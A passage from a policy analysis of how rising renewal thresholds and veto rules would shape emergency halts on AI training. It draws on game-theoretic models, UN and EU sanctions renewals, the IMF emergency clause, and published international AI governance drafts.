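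| 11 | 80 percent (12 votes) | 6 | 2 |

The wait is the same in every row because the supporters always fall short by one step. What happens next depends on where the thresholds start for the new emergency, which Ackerman's note does not specify. If they start again from the bottom, ten states can keep a halt in force for four months out of every six. If they continue from the step at which the new declaration passed, the same ten states can declare a halt at 60 percent but cannot renew it at 70, so it is in force for two months out of every four.

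A two-month gap might be long enough to free a wrongly detained person, but in a halt on AI training it could also be long enough to complete a dangerous training run. An intermittent halt might therefore achieve very little while still imposing most of the burdens of a continuous one.

Ackerman's scheme has a stronger barrier to repeated declarations because it requires an actual attack. He rejected "clear and present danger" as a test, arguing that security services always describe threats as serious and keep the supporting documents secret. Some people suggested to him a minimum of 1,000 deaths, but he preferred to leave the scale of the attack to political judgment, with a quick vote in the legislature as a check.

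The equivalent for a council would be to require a new accident before each new halt. That would prevent most resets, but it would also prevent the council from calling a halt when it had convincing evidence of a danger that had not yet caused harm. A council that wants to act on such evidence has to rely more on the voting rule.

It also has to decide what counts as a new measure. Supporters could change the computing limit slightly, or cover a different list of chips, and call the result a new measure. If a simple majority decides whether it is new, the states that want the reset can approve it themselves. Intelsat had a similar problem under its later rules, because substantive decisions needed more votes than procedural ones. The chairman decided which kind a proposal was, and only a two-thirds majority of the board could overrule him.

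### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

A council's voting rule affects what states are willing to adopt as well as what they can renew. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) studied this effect in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, for decisions that stay in force until the parties agree to change them.

In the basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, such as a halt and no halt. The current policy stays in force unless both agree to change it, and the result becomes the default for the next round. Circumstances change from round to round, so either player may sometimes want a halt and sometimes not, but one of them always values a halt more than the other does. Both care about future rounds.

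Each player therefore votes partly to protect its future position. The player that values the halt more may keep it after the danger has passed, for fear that the other will refuse to bring it back. The player that values it less may reject a halt it currently wants because it fears never getting rid of it. Because each expects the other to behave this way, the default lasts longer and both have more reason to fight over it.

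In a numerical example from the 2011 draft of Dziuda and Loeper's paper, both players prefer the same policy on average, one clearly and the other only slightly. Their preferences conflict in 34 percent of rounds, but their votes conflict in 77 percent. If the players are patient enough and differ enough, they almost never agree to change anything. According to the published paper, such gridlock can occur even between players with very similar preferences if they are patient enough.

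Automatic expiry removes this problem in the model. If the policy returns to the same default after every round, a vote has no effect on later bargaining, and each player votes for what it wants now. In the example, conflicting votes would fall from 77 to 34 percent. A state that wants a six-month halt can vote for one without worrying that it might be unable to end it.

Dziuda and Loeper note that the default has to suit the circumstances, and that a fixed one can do worse than a continuing policy if conditions change rarely, though probably not by much. Expiry also has to be automatic, because if the players can choose whether to attach an expiry date, one that likes the new policy may refuse so that the policy becomes the next default.

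Supermajorities have the opposite effect. In a council of 15 where eight votes can both start and end a halt, the state in the middle decides both questions and has no future veto to fear. If each change takes 12 votes, starting a halt depends on the twelfth most willing state, and ending it depends on the fourth most willing. The 2010 draft gives three reasons why a higher threshold then makes change less likely:

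- the states whose votes decide the matter have more divergent preferences;
- states with more extreme preferences vote more strategically to protect the default they want;
- the greater risk of deadlock makes the default more important, so these states vote even more strategically.

*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) likewise finds that strategic polarisation grows when the rules require more consensus and when the policy environment is more volatile.

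A rising renewal threshold combines automatic expiry, which encourages agreement in this model, with supermajorities, which discourage it. These influences do not simply cancel out. According to the 2010 draft, only the divergence of preferences matters if the default is fixed, because the other two effects depend on states trying to control the next default. Under a renewal rule, the remaining effect also works in one direction. The eighth most willing state is decisive under simple majority, and the ninth, eleventh and twelfth are decisive at 60, 70 and 80 percent. Deadlock now ends a halt that most states may want to keep, rather than preserving one that most want to end.

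Ackerman's remedy for resets complicates this conclusion because it again links one vote to the next. Dziuda and Loeper do not model a threshold that depends on past votes, but their 2011 draft shows how making a policy harder to end than to adopt can backfire. In one example, a simple majority of three voters can adopt a policy, but only a unanimous vote can end it. If the voters ignored the future, this rule would raise the share of time the policy is in force from 31 to 45 percent. When they think ahead, the share falls to 0.04 percent, because the voter whose consent is needed for adoption refuses to risk being stuck with the policy.

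Because an emergency measure is hard to restore after it lapses, rather than hard to end, the same reasoning suggests that states may make the opposite mistake. A state that thinks the danger has passed may still vote to renew a halt, because restoring it within the next two months could take 12 votes. Supporters might also delay the first declaration if they expect a greater danger later, so as not to use up the months with low thresholds. Both effects should be weaker if the council can quickly lower the threshold after a new accident.

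### Milder or harsher first measures

Ackerman expected harder later votes to make emergencies milder from the start. He also thought that which powers were granted would affect how people voted. He wanted to exclude censorship partly because a censored opposition would have a reason to end the emergency early just to speak freely. By the same reasoning, a halt that left ordinary uses of AI alone would give doubtful states one less reason to oppose renewal.

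The contrary argument is that supporters who expect to lose the next vote will put as much as they can into the first measure. Either argument can be right, depending on how hard the next vote is. Suppose supporters gain 4 from a mild first measure, 7 from a harsh one, and another 10 from renewal. The harsh measure gives them 3 more immediately, so restraint is better for them only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 30 percentage points. The table uses invented chances to show the pattern.

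| Next vote | Chance of renewal, mild | Chance of renewal, harsh | Expected gain, mild | Expected gain, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 13.5 | 16 |
| Uncertain | 60% | 20% | 10 | 9 |
| Almost hopeless | 20% | 5% | 6 | 7.5 |

Supporters choose the mild measure only when their conduct can plausibly change the result of the next vote. If that vote is easy, they can win it without restraint, and if it is almost hopeless, restraint does not help them enough.

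Ackerman expected the 80 percent step to end almost every emergency, but supporters have little reason for restraint if they are nearly certain to lose that vote. The moderating effect therefore has to come mainly from the 60 and 70 percent votes. In a council of 15 with 11 firm supporters, those votes are safe, and only the 80 percent vote is in doubt. With eight firm supporters, the supporters need a doubter's vote to reach even 60 percent, so they have reason to be careful from the beginning.

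The argument for a harsher first measure seems in one respect stronger for states than for Ackerman's legislators. An executive that abuses its powers may lose votes throughout the legislature as the public learns of the victims. A council, by contrast, can often predict which governments will oppose the next renewal, and some of them, such as a frontier AI state whose companies bear most of the cost, may oppose even a mild halt. Supporters then gain little by showing that state restraint, unless doing so wins over other governments. But the council depends on governments to carry out its decisions, and a state that considers the first measure excessive may refuse to comply long before the renewal vote.

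## What happened when a minority could stop a renewal

No council of states appears to have used a rising renewal threshold. Ackerman found one existing rule of this kind, in South Africa, but it applies to a national parliament. The nearest evidence comes from councils where a single state can stop a renewal. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto, and the Council of the EU needs unanimity to renew sanctions.

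Such renewals resemble only the last step of a rising threshold, when it is high enough for one government to block a renewal alone. They cannot show how governments behave as the threshold rises from 60 to 70 or 80 percent. Even Ackerman's highest step, 80 percent, is easier to meet than these rules. With equal votes, blocking a renewal would take four of the Security Council's 15 members, or six of the EU's 27.

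### Aid to north-west Syria

In July 2014 the Security Council authorised UN agencies to bring aid into areas outside the Syrian government's control without its consent. The authorisation had an expiry date, and from 2017 members struggled to agree on renewals. *In Hindsight* (2023), a review by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, describes how the number of border crossings had fallen from the original four to one by 2020.

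The authorisation for the last crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, expired on 10 July 2023. Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the Council's texts on the subject, had proposed another 12 months, and Russia had offered six. The three African members and the United Arab Emirates suggested nine months, and all ten elected members supported that compromise. On the day of expiry the Emirates passed on changes that Russia and Syria wanted, including a term of six months with three more if the Syrian government agreed in writing. Brazil and Switzerland left these changes out because they expected most members to reject them.

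The Council voted the next day. The nine-month draft got 13 votes, but China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's six-month draft got two votes, its own and China's. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. All 15 members had therefore voted for one renewal or the other, but the authorisation still lapsed, which shows that disagreement about length can be enough to end a measure that expires by default.

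According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*, both sides gave practical reasons for the renewal length they preferred. France objected that a six-month renewal would leave Syria facing uncertainty in winter, and that aid agencies needed a year to plan. Syria's ambassador said six months would allow for an evaluation.

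Russia had cast four earlier vetoes on the aid operation since 2019. After each one, the Council agreed on a text that Russia could accept, so a veto had come to look like a stage in the negotiations. In 2023 Russia stopped negotiating. Security Council Report notes that many members and officials had expected the operation to end eventually, but that its abrupt end surprised many.

Russia may have had less to lose by then, because its ally Syria could offer an alternative. After an earthquake in February 2023, the Syrian government had agreed to open two other crossings, and Russia's ambassador mentioned them when he defended the veto. On 13 July Syria allowed the UN to use Bab al-Hawa as well for six months, on condition that UN staff did not communicate with groups that Syria called terrorist and that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervised the distribution of aid.

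The UN's humanitarian office accepted this permission as a legal basis for the deliveries but objected to its conditions. The Council's monitoring of the aid convoys ended when the authorisation lapsed. The lapse thus gave control of the crossing to the government that the Council had bypassed for nine years.

### Two more Russian vetoes

Since 2009 a panel of eight experts had reported to the Security Council on how states were carrying out its sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. It postponed a vote planned for 22 March 2024 to allow more time for negotiations, which apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. The panel's mandate ran out at the end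 of April, according to CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024).

Russia's veto could end only the part of the arrangement that needed a renewal vote. The sanctions themselves stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Russia had wanted the Council to renew them annually too, which would have given each permanent member a yearly chance to end them.

In a joint statement that Japan's UN mission published in 2024, five members of the Council accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself. The five were Russia's opponents in the dispute, but if they were right, Russia used its veto partly to protect itself. A frontier AI state with a sole veto would be in a similar position if the council's inspectors found violations on its territory.

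The United States soon began looking for another way to monitor the sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reported. In October 2024, the United States and ten partners, including Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team can investigate and publish reports, but it has no mandate from the Security Council. China and Russia, which both had experts on the old panel, do not take part.

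Russia had also vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali in August 2023, with China again abstaining. Mali's military government had asked the Council to end them. Here the travel bans and asset freezes also had an expiry date, so they lapsed along with the mandate of the experts who monitored them. No other body of states took them over.

The Syrian and North Korean renewals each received 13 of 15 votes, or 87 percent, enough to pass Ackerman's highest threshold. However, those votes may overstate the real support. Security Council Report writes that nobody expected either Syrian draft to pass. A government with doubts can safely vote for a measure it knows another state will veto, but under a rising threshold its vote might decide the result.

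### The EU's six-monthly votes on Russia

The EU has two main sets of sanctions on Russia. One restricts trade, finance and energy. The other freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, and imposes travel bans on the people listed. Both date from 2014, and until 2026 the Council of the EU normally had to renew each unanimously every six months. Together they have come up for renewal more than 40 times, and neither has lapsed.

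Hungary threatened several times to withhold its consent. In January 2025 it delayed the renewal of the economic sanctions until the European Commission issued a statement on energy security that addressed Hungary's complaints about gas supplies. In March it demanded that the Council take several people off the sanctions list, and the Council dropped four, including a Russian minister and a sister of the metals tycoon Alisher Usmanov. That summer Slovakia delayed a new package of sanctions, rather than a renewal, for weeks. It gave way after the Commission sent written assurances about gas.

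The Council sometimes removes people from the sanctions list because they have died or because the legal case against them has weakened, so the number of removals is not a count of successful threats. The March 2026 renewal removed two people, and five more who had died, from a list of about 2,600, according to UNN's *EU extends personal sanctions for aggression against Ukraine for another six months* (2026).

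After a change of government in Hungary, supporters of the sanctions on Russia tried to hold fewer renewal votes. In June 2026 EU leaders agreed to renew the economic sanctions for 12 months instead of six. A Slovak television report, ta3's *Lídri EÚ predĺžili sankcie proti Rusku o ďalších dvanásť mesiacov* (2026), described this as leaving less room for vetoes. The Council then extended the sanctions to 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

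The list of sanctioned people and organisations was due to expire on 15 September 2026, and most governments also wanted a longer renewal for it. Slovakia rejected a 12-month renewal in early September, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС не зміг домовитися про продовження санкцій проти Росії*, a Ukrainian report. It wanted the Council to remove two billionaires from the list. France then supported removing one of them, Usmanov, as Zoria (2026) reported in *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov*.

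France surprised other members by asking for Usmanov to be removed from the EU's Russia sanctions list. The rest of the Council had rarely outvoted France, so little in its voting record suggested that it might hold up a renewal. France cited national security, and Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) connected the request with a prisoner release involving Azerbaijan. Luxembourg then asked for the removal of Mikhail Fridman, a businessman who was pursuing a $16 billion claim against the country.

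On 14 September EU ambassadors failed to agree even on the usual six-month renewal and instead extended the sanctions list by seven days (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026). On the last day of this extension they reached a compromise that took Usmanov and Fridman off the list and kept the roughly 3,000 remaining entries on it for three years (The Express Tribune, *EU renews Russia sanctions*, 2026).

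Latvia, the last holdout, objected to the removals but eventually abstained and planned to impose its own sanctions. Its prime minister also said that France had agreed to start talks about Latvia joining a French nuclear deterrence initiative. He did not say this was in exchange for the abstention, and it may not have been. *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) cites a diplomat as saying that Belgium abstained too.

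Latvia could let a deal it opposed pass without voting for it, because an abstention does not block a unanimous decision. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, explains that an abstaining state can also make a formal statement that frees it from applying the decision, although it must not obstruct the others. The decision fails only if at least a third of the member states, with at least a third of the EU's population, abstain in this way. Abstention therefore gives a state with doubts a third option besides consent and a veto, but not in a council that counts abstentions as votes against renewal.

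The compromise renewed the measure for three years, or six of the usual six-month periods, so supporters avoided five further votes at which a government could have made demands.

The longer period also changed who benefits from unanimity. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) gives the expiry date as 22 September 2029. Until then, the list stays in force unless the Council changes it, and any change needs unanimity, so a single government can prevent the others from lifting the sanctions early.

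### Taking the recurring vote away

The most valuable part of the sanctions no longer depended on these votes. In 2022 the EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets in its territory, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. While the freeze still needed renewal, Russia could have taken the money back if one government had refused. In December 2025 the EU also wanted to use the assets to support a large loan to Ukraine, and Euronews reported fears that the United States might seek control of them for a settlement with Moscow.

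On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ban any transfer of the assets to Russia. The article allows economic measures in a crisis with only a qualified majority and no vote in the European Parliament. Twenty-five members voted in favour and two against, according to LaPresse's *EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). The two were Hungary and Slovakia.

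The ban has no fixed expiry date. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), it ends when Russia has stopped the war, has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harm to the EU's economy, and no longer seriously threatens that economy. The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that, but no vote has to follow a review.

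Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that the Council would end the ban by amending the regulation, which requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority. Under the old rule, one state could end the freeze by withholding its vote, whereas now a blocking minority can keep it in place. Thirteen states are enough to block an amendment, because it needs 15 of 27 votes, and fewer are enough if they represent more than 35 percent of the population.

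| | Freeze under the sanctions rules | Ban under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | ends after six months | continues |
| To keep it | unanimous vote every six months | no vote |
| To end it | one state refuses renewal | Commission proposal and qualified majority |

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement to the minutes saying the step should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. At least one of them, Belgium, had voted for the ban. Governments that supported this freeze had reason to worry about the method, since a majority could later use it against them.

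Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), a legal analysis by Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, makes the case against the regulation. EU law separates foreign policy, where governments have a veto, from economic policy, where they usually don't. If a measure could fall under either, its main purpose decides which procedure applies. Leichsenring and Popp argue that freezing a foreign state's assets is a typical sanction, that the new ban is almost identical to the old one, and that the Commission proposed it as part of a plan to finance Ukraine. No earlier sanctions had been based on Article 122.

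In its defence, the Council argues that the money would help Russia prolong the war and carry out more sabotage and cyber-attacks in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy. Leichsenring and Popp consider this connection too indirect. A reader, Bruno Striebel, replied under their article that the current wording of the treaty provision separating the two fields was ambiguous and that the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted it. Leichsenring agreed that the court had not decided the point but thought its other rulings favoured his view.

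They expected a challenge from Russia to fail but thought one from an outvoted member state such as Hungary might succeed. If the court annulled the regulation, the freeze would again depend on unanimous renewals, and the assets would be weaker security for the €90 billion loan that the EU had by then agreed to give Ukraine. No court appears to have ruled on the regulation by early December 2026. The European Parliament has brought a separate case against an earlier use of Article 122, for defence loans. It supports the loans but disputes their legal basis.

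Kreilinger warned that outvoted governments might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. Slovakia's refusal in September 2026 is weak evidence of such retaliation, because its demand concerned two billionaires, and France, which joined it, had not opposed the ban.

The EU had other ways to avoid vetoes. Duval points out that its treaties already allow majority votes on sanctions in some cases, such as when carrying out a strategy that EU leaders have adopted unanimously. Most governments have resisted using these provisions, partly for fear of losing their own vetoes. They were more willing to remove one recurring vote in a single emergency than to weaken the veto in general.

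Supporters of a halt on AI training could do something similar to the move to Article 122 if a treaty let them adopt permanent rules with fewer votes than they would need for the next renewal.

### The IMF's emergency clause

The IMF makes an emergency measure harder to extend by giving the decision to a different body rather than raising the threshold. Article XXVII of its founding treaty lets the Executive Board suspend certain rules, including some on lending, repayment and charges, for up to a year if an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten the IMF's activities. Only the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, can extend the suspension, for up to two more years and only if it finds that the emergency continues. Both decisions need 85 percent of the total voting power.

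The treaty contained a different version, as Article XVI, until a general revision took effect in 1978.

| | Before 1978 | Since 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| First suspension | Executive directors, unanimously | Executive Board, 85 percent of votes |
| Longest first period | 120 days | 1 year |
| Extension | Board of Governors, 80 percent of votes | Board of Governors, 85 percent of votes |
| Longest extension | 240 days | 2 years |
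| Further extension | only by amending the treaty | none under the clause |
| Early end | majority of votes on the executive board | majority of votes on the executive board |

Under the old version, the executive directors had to call a meeting of the governors as soon as they suspended a rule. The required majority then fell from unanimity among the directors to 80 percent of the governors' votes. The drafters seem to have relied on higher-ranking decision-makers and a firm time limit, rather than a rising majority, to contain an emergency. Without an amendment, a suspension could last less than a year in total, compared with three years now.

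Moving the decision to a higher body matters less when the same governments control both bodies. A governor is usually a country's finance minister or the head of its central bank, and a director who represents only that country would normally follow the same government's policy. With an 85 percent threshold, the United States alone can veto both the suspension and its extension.

The change of body has more effect on countries that share a director. On the Executive Board the director casts all their votes together, but on the Board of Governors each country casts its own. A small member of the group led by the Netherlands and Belgium could therefore oppose an extension even if its director had voted for the suspension. Moving the vote to the Board of Governors can thus change who blocks an extension, even though the percentage stays the same.

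The IMF does not appear to have used either version, so its record does not show how often governments would extend an emergency. It had an obvious occasion to use the old one in August 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold and several countries let their currencies float, contrary to the IMF's rules. The old clause allowed the IMF to suspend some of its exchange-rate rules, but members broke them without a formal suspension. This suggests that states may break a rule when the emergency procedure requires too much agreement or allows too little time.

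### How often a holdout ended the measure

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) lists 13 occasions from 2022 to 2025 on which the General Assembly debated a Security Council veto under a new procedure. Four of these vetoes were against renewals, and Russia cast each of them alone. After its July 2022 veto, the Council renewed the Syrian aid operation for six months instead of the 12 that most members wanted. The next table adds the three EU disputes described above.

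| Disputed renewal | Main holdouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to Syria, July 2022 | Russia | shorter renewal |
| Aid to Syria, July 2023 | Russia | authorisation ended |
| Mali sanctions, August 2023 | Russia | sanctions ended |
| North Korea panel, March 2024 | Russia | panel ended |
| EU economic sanctions, January 2025 | Hungary | renewed after a statement on energy |
| EU list, March 2025 | Hungary | renewed without four people |
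| EU list, September 2026 | Slovakia, France, Luxembourg, Latvia | renewed for three years without two people |

In these seven disputes, blocking states ended three measures, all in the Security Council, and won concessions in four. EU governments bargain with one another every week about money, energy and other matters, so they can usually find something to offer a holdout, and a government that ends a common policy still needs its partners' votes on other issues. After it invaded Ukraine, Russia had far less to gain from good relations with the Council's Western members. The holdouts' demands also differed. France and Luxembourg each asked for one person's removal, which was easy to concede, whereas Russia opposed the Mali sanctions and the panel's work more generally, so a concession may have been impossible.

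Supporters in the EU changed the procedure three times within a year. They moved the central bank's assets to Article 122 in December 2025, then lengthened the terms of the two sets of sanctions in June and September 2026. They acted before a renewal failed because Hungary's threats had made the votes look unsafe. The first change needed only a qualified majority, but the other two needed the consent of every government that might later want to block a renewal, and in September that consent was part of a bargain. In the Security Council, the veto is part of the UN Charter, so supporters could only build a substitute outside the Council.

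With an 80 percent threshold and one vote per state, none of the seven renewals would have failed if governments had acted in the same way. Three or four EU governments held out in September 2026, fewer than the six needed to block at that threshold, and Latvia opposed the concessions rather than the sanctions. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about sole vetoes but almost none about blocking minorities of four or six states, which would have to stay united while supporters of renewal tried to win over one of their members.

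Seven disputes are also too few to give reliable rates, and they are not a fair sample. Most renewals pass without a public dispute, as the EU's record since 2014 illustrates, so a list of disputes makes renewals look more fragile than they are. The list includes nothing from the IAEA, the IMF or most other councils. It also omits the September 2025 vote on Iran, because the failure of that renewal brought sanctions back instead of ending them.

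Private bargains distort the record in the other direction. As in the EU's voting records, a "yes" can conceal a concession, and the expectation of a veto can keep a draft from reaching a vote. Security Council Report notes that decisions blocked by the threat of a veto also shape global security, and it discusses ways to document these "pocket vetoes". Many concessions, unlike lapses, are neither public nor easy to count. The table's four renewals involving concessions are therefore a minimum, and the true number is probably higher.

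## Which states could end an emergency halt under published AI proposals

Three published drafts for governing advanced AI specify who would vote on restricting it. None uses a rising renewal threshold, but one lets a single official make the initial decision and then requires unanimity for the first renewal. Either the United States or China could therefore block that renewal alone.

### From one official to unanimity

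Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if developers use present methods to build AI far smarter than humans. Their draft bans new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-leading models took in 2025, and requires monitoring and approval for runs above 10²².

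An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body handles the monitoring under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change three kinds of limit: the size of permitted training runs, the number of chips an owner can keep outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days. Keeping it in force longer requires the council's approval, and any member can veto the extension.

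| | Ackerman's emergency | Emergency change in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | executive alone, up to 2 weeks | Director-General alone, 30 days |
| First vote | simple majority | every council member |
| If it passes | lasts 2 to 3 months | no new expiry date |
| Later votes | 60, 70, then 80 percent | none |

The rules in the last two rows make the first vote harder to win. If both states approve the change, removing it later also takes consensus, so either state can keep it in force. On day 30, a government must choose between ending the change at once and accepting it for as long as the other government wants. A government that would accept the change for six months may therefore refuse. Dziuda and Loeper found the same problem in their model when each decision becomes the default for the next one.

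The draft leaves unclear whether a state could use its general veto over the technical body's decisions during the first 30 days. It also has no rule against imposing the same change again after it lapses. If a state had to wait until day 30 to use its veto, the Director-General could keep a restriction going against that state's wishes by reimposing it each time it lapsed, and the state could not dismiss the Director-General without the other state's consent. However, the Director-General also needs both states' consent for a second term, which is a reason not to try this.

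### More members, more vetoes

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. With two members, even a simple majority requires both votes, because a tie fails, so a rising threshold would make no difference until a third state joined. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but they want few members so that the agreement is easy to modify.

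Each new member adds a veto under consensus, but no state can block alone under Ackerman's steps once the council has at least five members with one vote each. The next table shows the chance that a council approves an emergency change if each member independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting it.

| Council members | By consensus | At an 80 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
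| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% |
| 9 | 39% | 77% |
| 15 | 21% | 94% |

The last column rises and falls because the number of votes needed is rounded up. An 80 percent threshold, for example, requires eight votes from nine members. The 90 percent figure is invented, and two rivals are unlikely to decide independently, but under consensus the chance of agreement still falls with each added member unless that member is certain to agree.

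### What a veto would release

Under the MIRI draft, a veto ends only the emergency change. The underlying ban has no expiry date, and amending it requires consensus. The UN's sanctions on North Korea similarly remained in force after the panel that monitored them ended. To escape the ban, a state must withdraw, which requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the council and the technical body can act to ensure that the state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

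A second rule limits what a veto can achieve by requiring large training runs to have written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose the Director-General responds by cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ operations, and China refuses to approve the cut. The limit returns to 10²⁴, but a Chinese developer that wants to use 5 × 10²³ operations still needs approval from both inspectors. The United States could therefore stop this run by refusing approval, even though it lost the vote on the general limit, and China could do the same to an American run.

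The other two kinds of limit have no such backstop. An owner can keep chips with the combined capacity of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If the Director-General reduced this limit to eight and one state vetoed the reduction, owners could again keep the capacity of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A veto could likewise let researchers return to work that an emergency change had restricted.

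A state could free itself most directly by vetoing a pause order. The technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The order lasts until the technical body considers the run safe, so it needs no renewal vote. But the general veto, read literally, also covers pause orders. The state that hosts the run could cancel the pause on the day it begins, and by then both inspectors would already have approved the run.

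### An earlier draft without vetoes

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same 30-day power to a Director-General but sets up a very different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the treaty's members elect ten more states for two-year terms. Each state on the council has one vote and no veto.

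After an emergency change, the council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes, and a majority of those present and voting keeps the change in force. If all 15 states vote, eight must vote against the change to stop it, so the United States and China would need six other states to join them.

Six states could also end the change by staying away from the vote. The council needs a quorum of two thirds of its members, or ten states, so it could not hold a valid vote without them, and the change would lapse after 30 days. This may be unintended, since the drafting notes describe approval by a simple majority of council members. Under that rule, eight states could also stop a change by abstaining, but a boycott by six would still be enough.

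The draft makes exemptions harder to approve than emergency changes. Allowing larger training runs for a purpose such as medical technology requires a two-thirds majority of the council, so six states can block it. Ackerman's rule, by contrast, makes emergency measures harder to extend than to end.

If this council adopted Ackerman's rising thresholds and counted all members, the United States and China would need only two allies to block a renewal that required 80 percent. The notes acknowledge that governments might not trust a central body with so much power, and suggest starting with the two countries alone. Scher and colleagues' draft starts that way.

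### A project in which one state has most of the votes

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different kind of body in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A group of countries would develop it together and stop training frontier models elsewhere. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. One aim is to give the developer time to pause, even for a few months, when progress becomes very fast.

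Members vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52 percent, and eight other founders share 15 percent: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries in good standing, which neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members, share another 10 percent. Countries and companies that join later can buy the remaining 23 percent.

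Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how to enforce the rules. A pause in training is not listed among them, so the United States could apparently start or end one alone.

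The next table assumes instead that the members treat a halt as a major decision and raise the vote threshold at each renewal, as Ackerman proposed. It applies his steps to MacAskill's shares, counting all equity as votes and treating each group as a bloc.

| Threshold | Votes needed to stop renewal | Who can stop it without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 or more | nobody (the others have 48) |
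| 60 percent | more than 40 | all three other groups together |
| 70 percent | more than 30 | later buyers with either of the other groups |
| 80 percent | more than 20 | later buyers alone, or the eight founders with the countries in good standing |

The United States can block a halt at every step, including the first, so the rising threshold doesn't add to that power. It instead helps the other members end a halt that the United States wants to keep.

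Under the sole-veto rule, the eight smaller founders together have enough votes to block a renewal only if the threshold is above 85 percent, because everyone else has 85 percent of the votes. The second condition gives them far more power. It requires six of the nine founders, or two thirds, to approve a major decision, so any four can block one. If the eight had equal shares, four of them would hold only 7.5 percent of the equity. Four founders could block every renewal if this condition stayed at two thirds. If it rose with the vote threshold, the number needed to block would fall from five at the first approval to four, three and finally two.

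### When part of the equity has no vote

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the founders' condition, so a major decision needs only two thirds of the votes. Under both versions, companies can buy equity but get no votes, which raises the voting share of every voting country, above all the United States.

The treaty also does not make clear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. It ties votes to equity, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The table shows the shares for each possibility.

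| Who votes | United States | Eight other founders | Eight can block above | US alone has two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52.0% | 15.0% | 85.0% | no |
| All except the later buyers' 23 percent | 67.5% | 19.5% | 80.5% | yes |
| All except the 10 percent for good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | 83.3% | no |
| Founders only | 77.6% | 22.4% | 77.6% | yes |

MacAskill wants major decisions to place meaningful limits on American power. They do if all equity carries votes, because the United States then needs nearly 15 more points to reach two thirds, almost exactly what the other eight founders hold together. But if equity sold to companies carries no votes, the United States has two thirds of the votes once companies buy at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, even when countries in good standing can vote. The project would sell this equity in stages, so if unsold equity also carries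 no votes, the United States would have two thirds from the start.

Under the appendix, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. If it could not get 80 percent for a renewal, it could first amend the treaty to lower the threshold. The founders' condition makes this harder, because the United States would need five other founders to agree. Even then, a coalition that met both two-thirds tests could remove an 80 percent requirement it could not meet.

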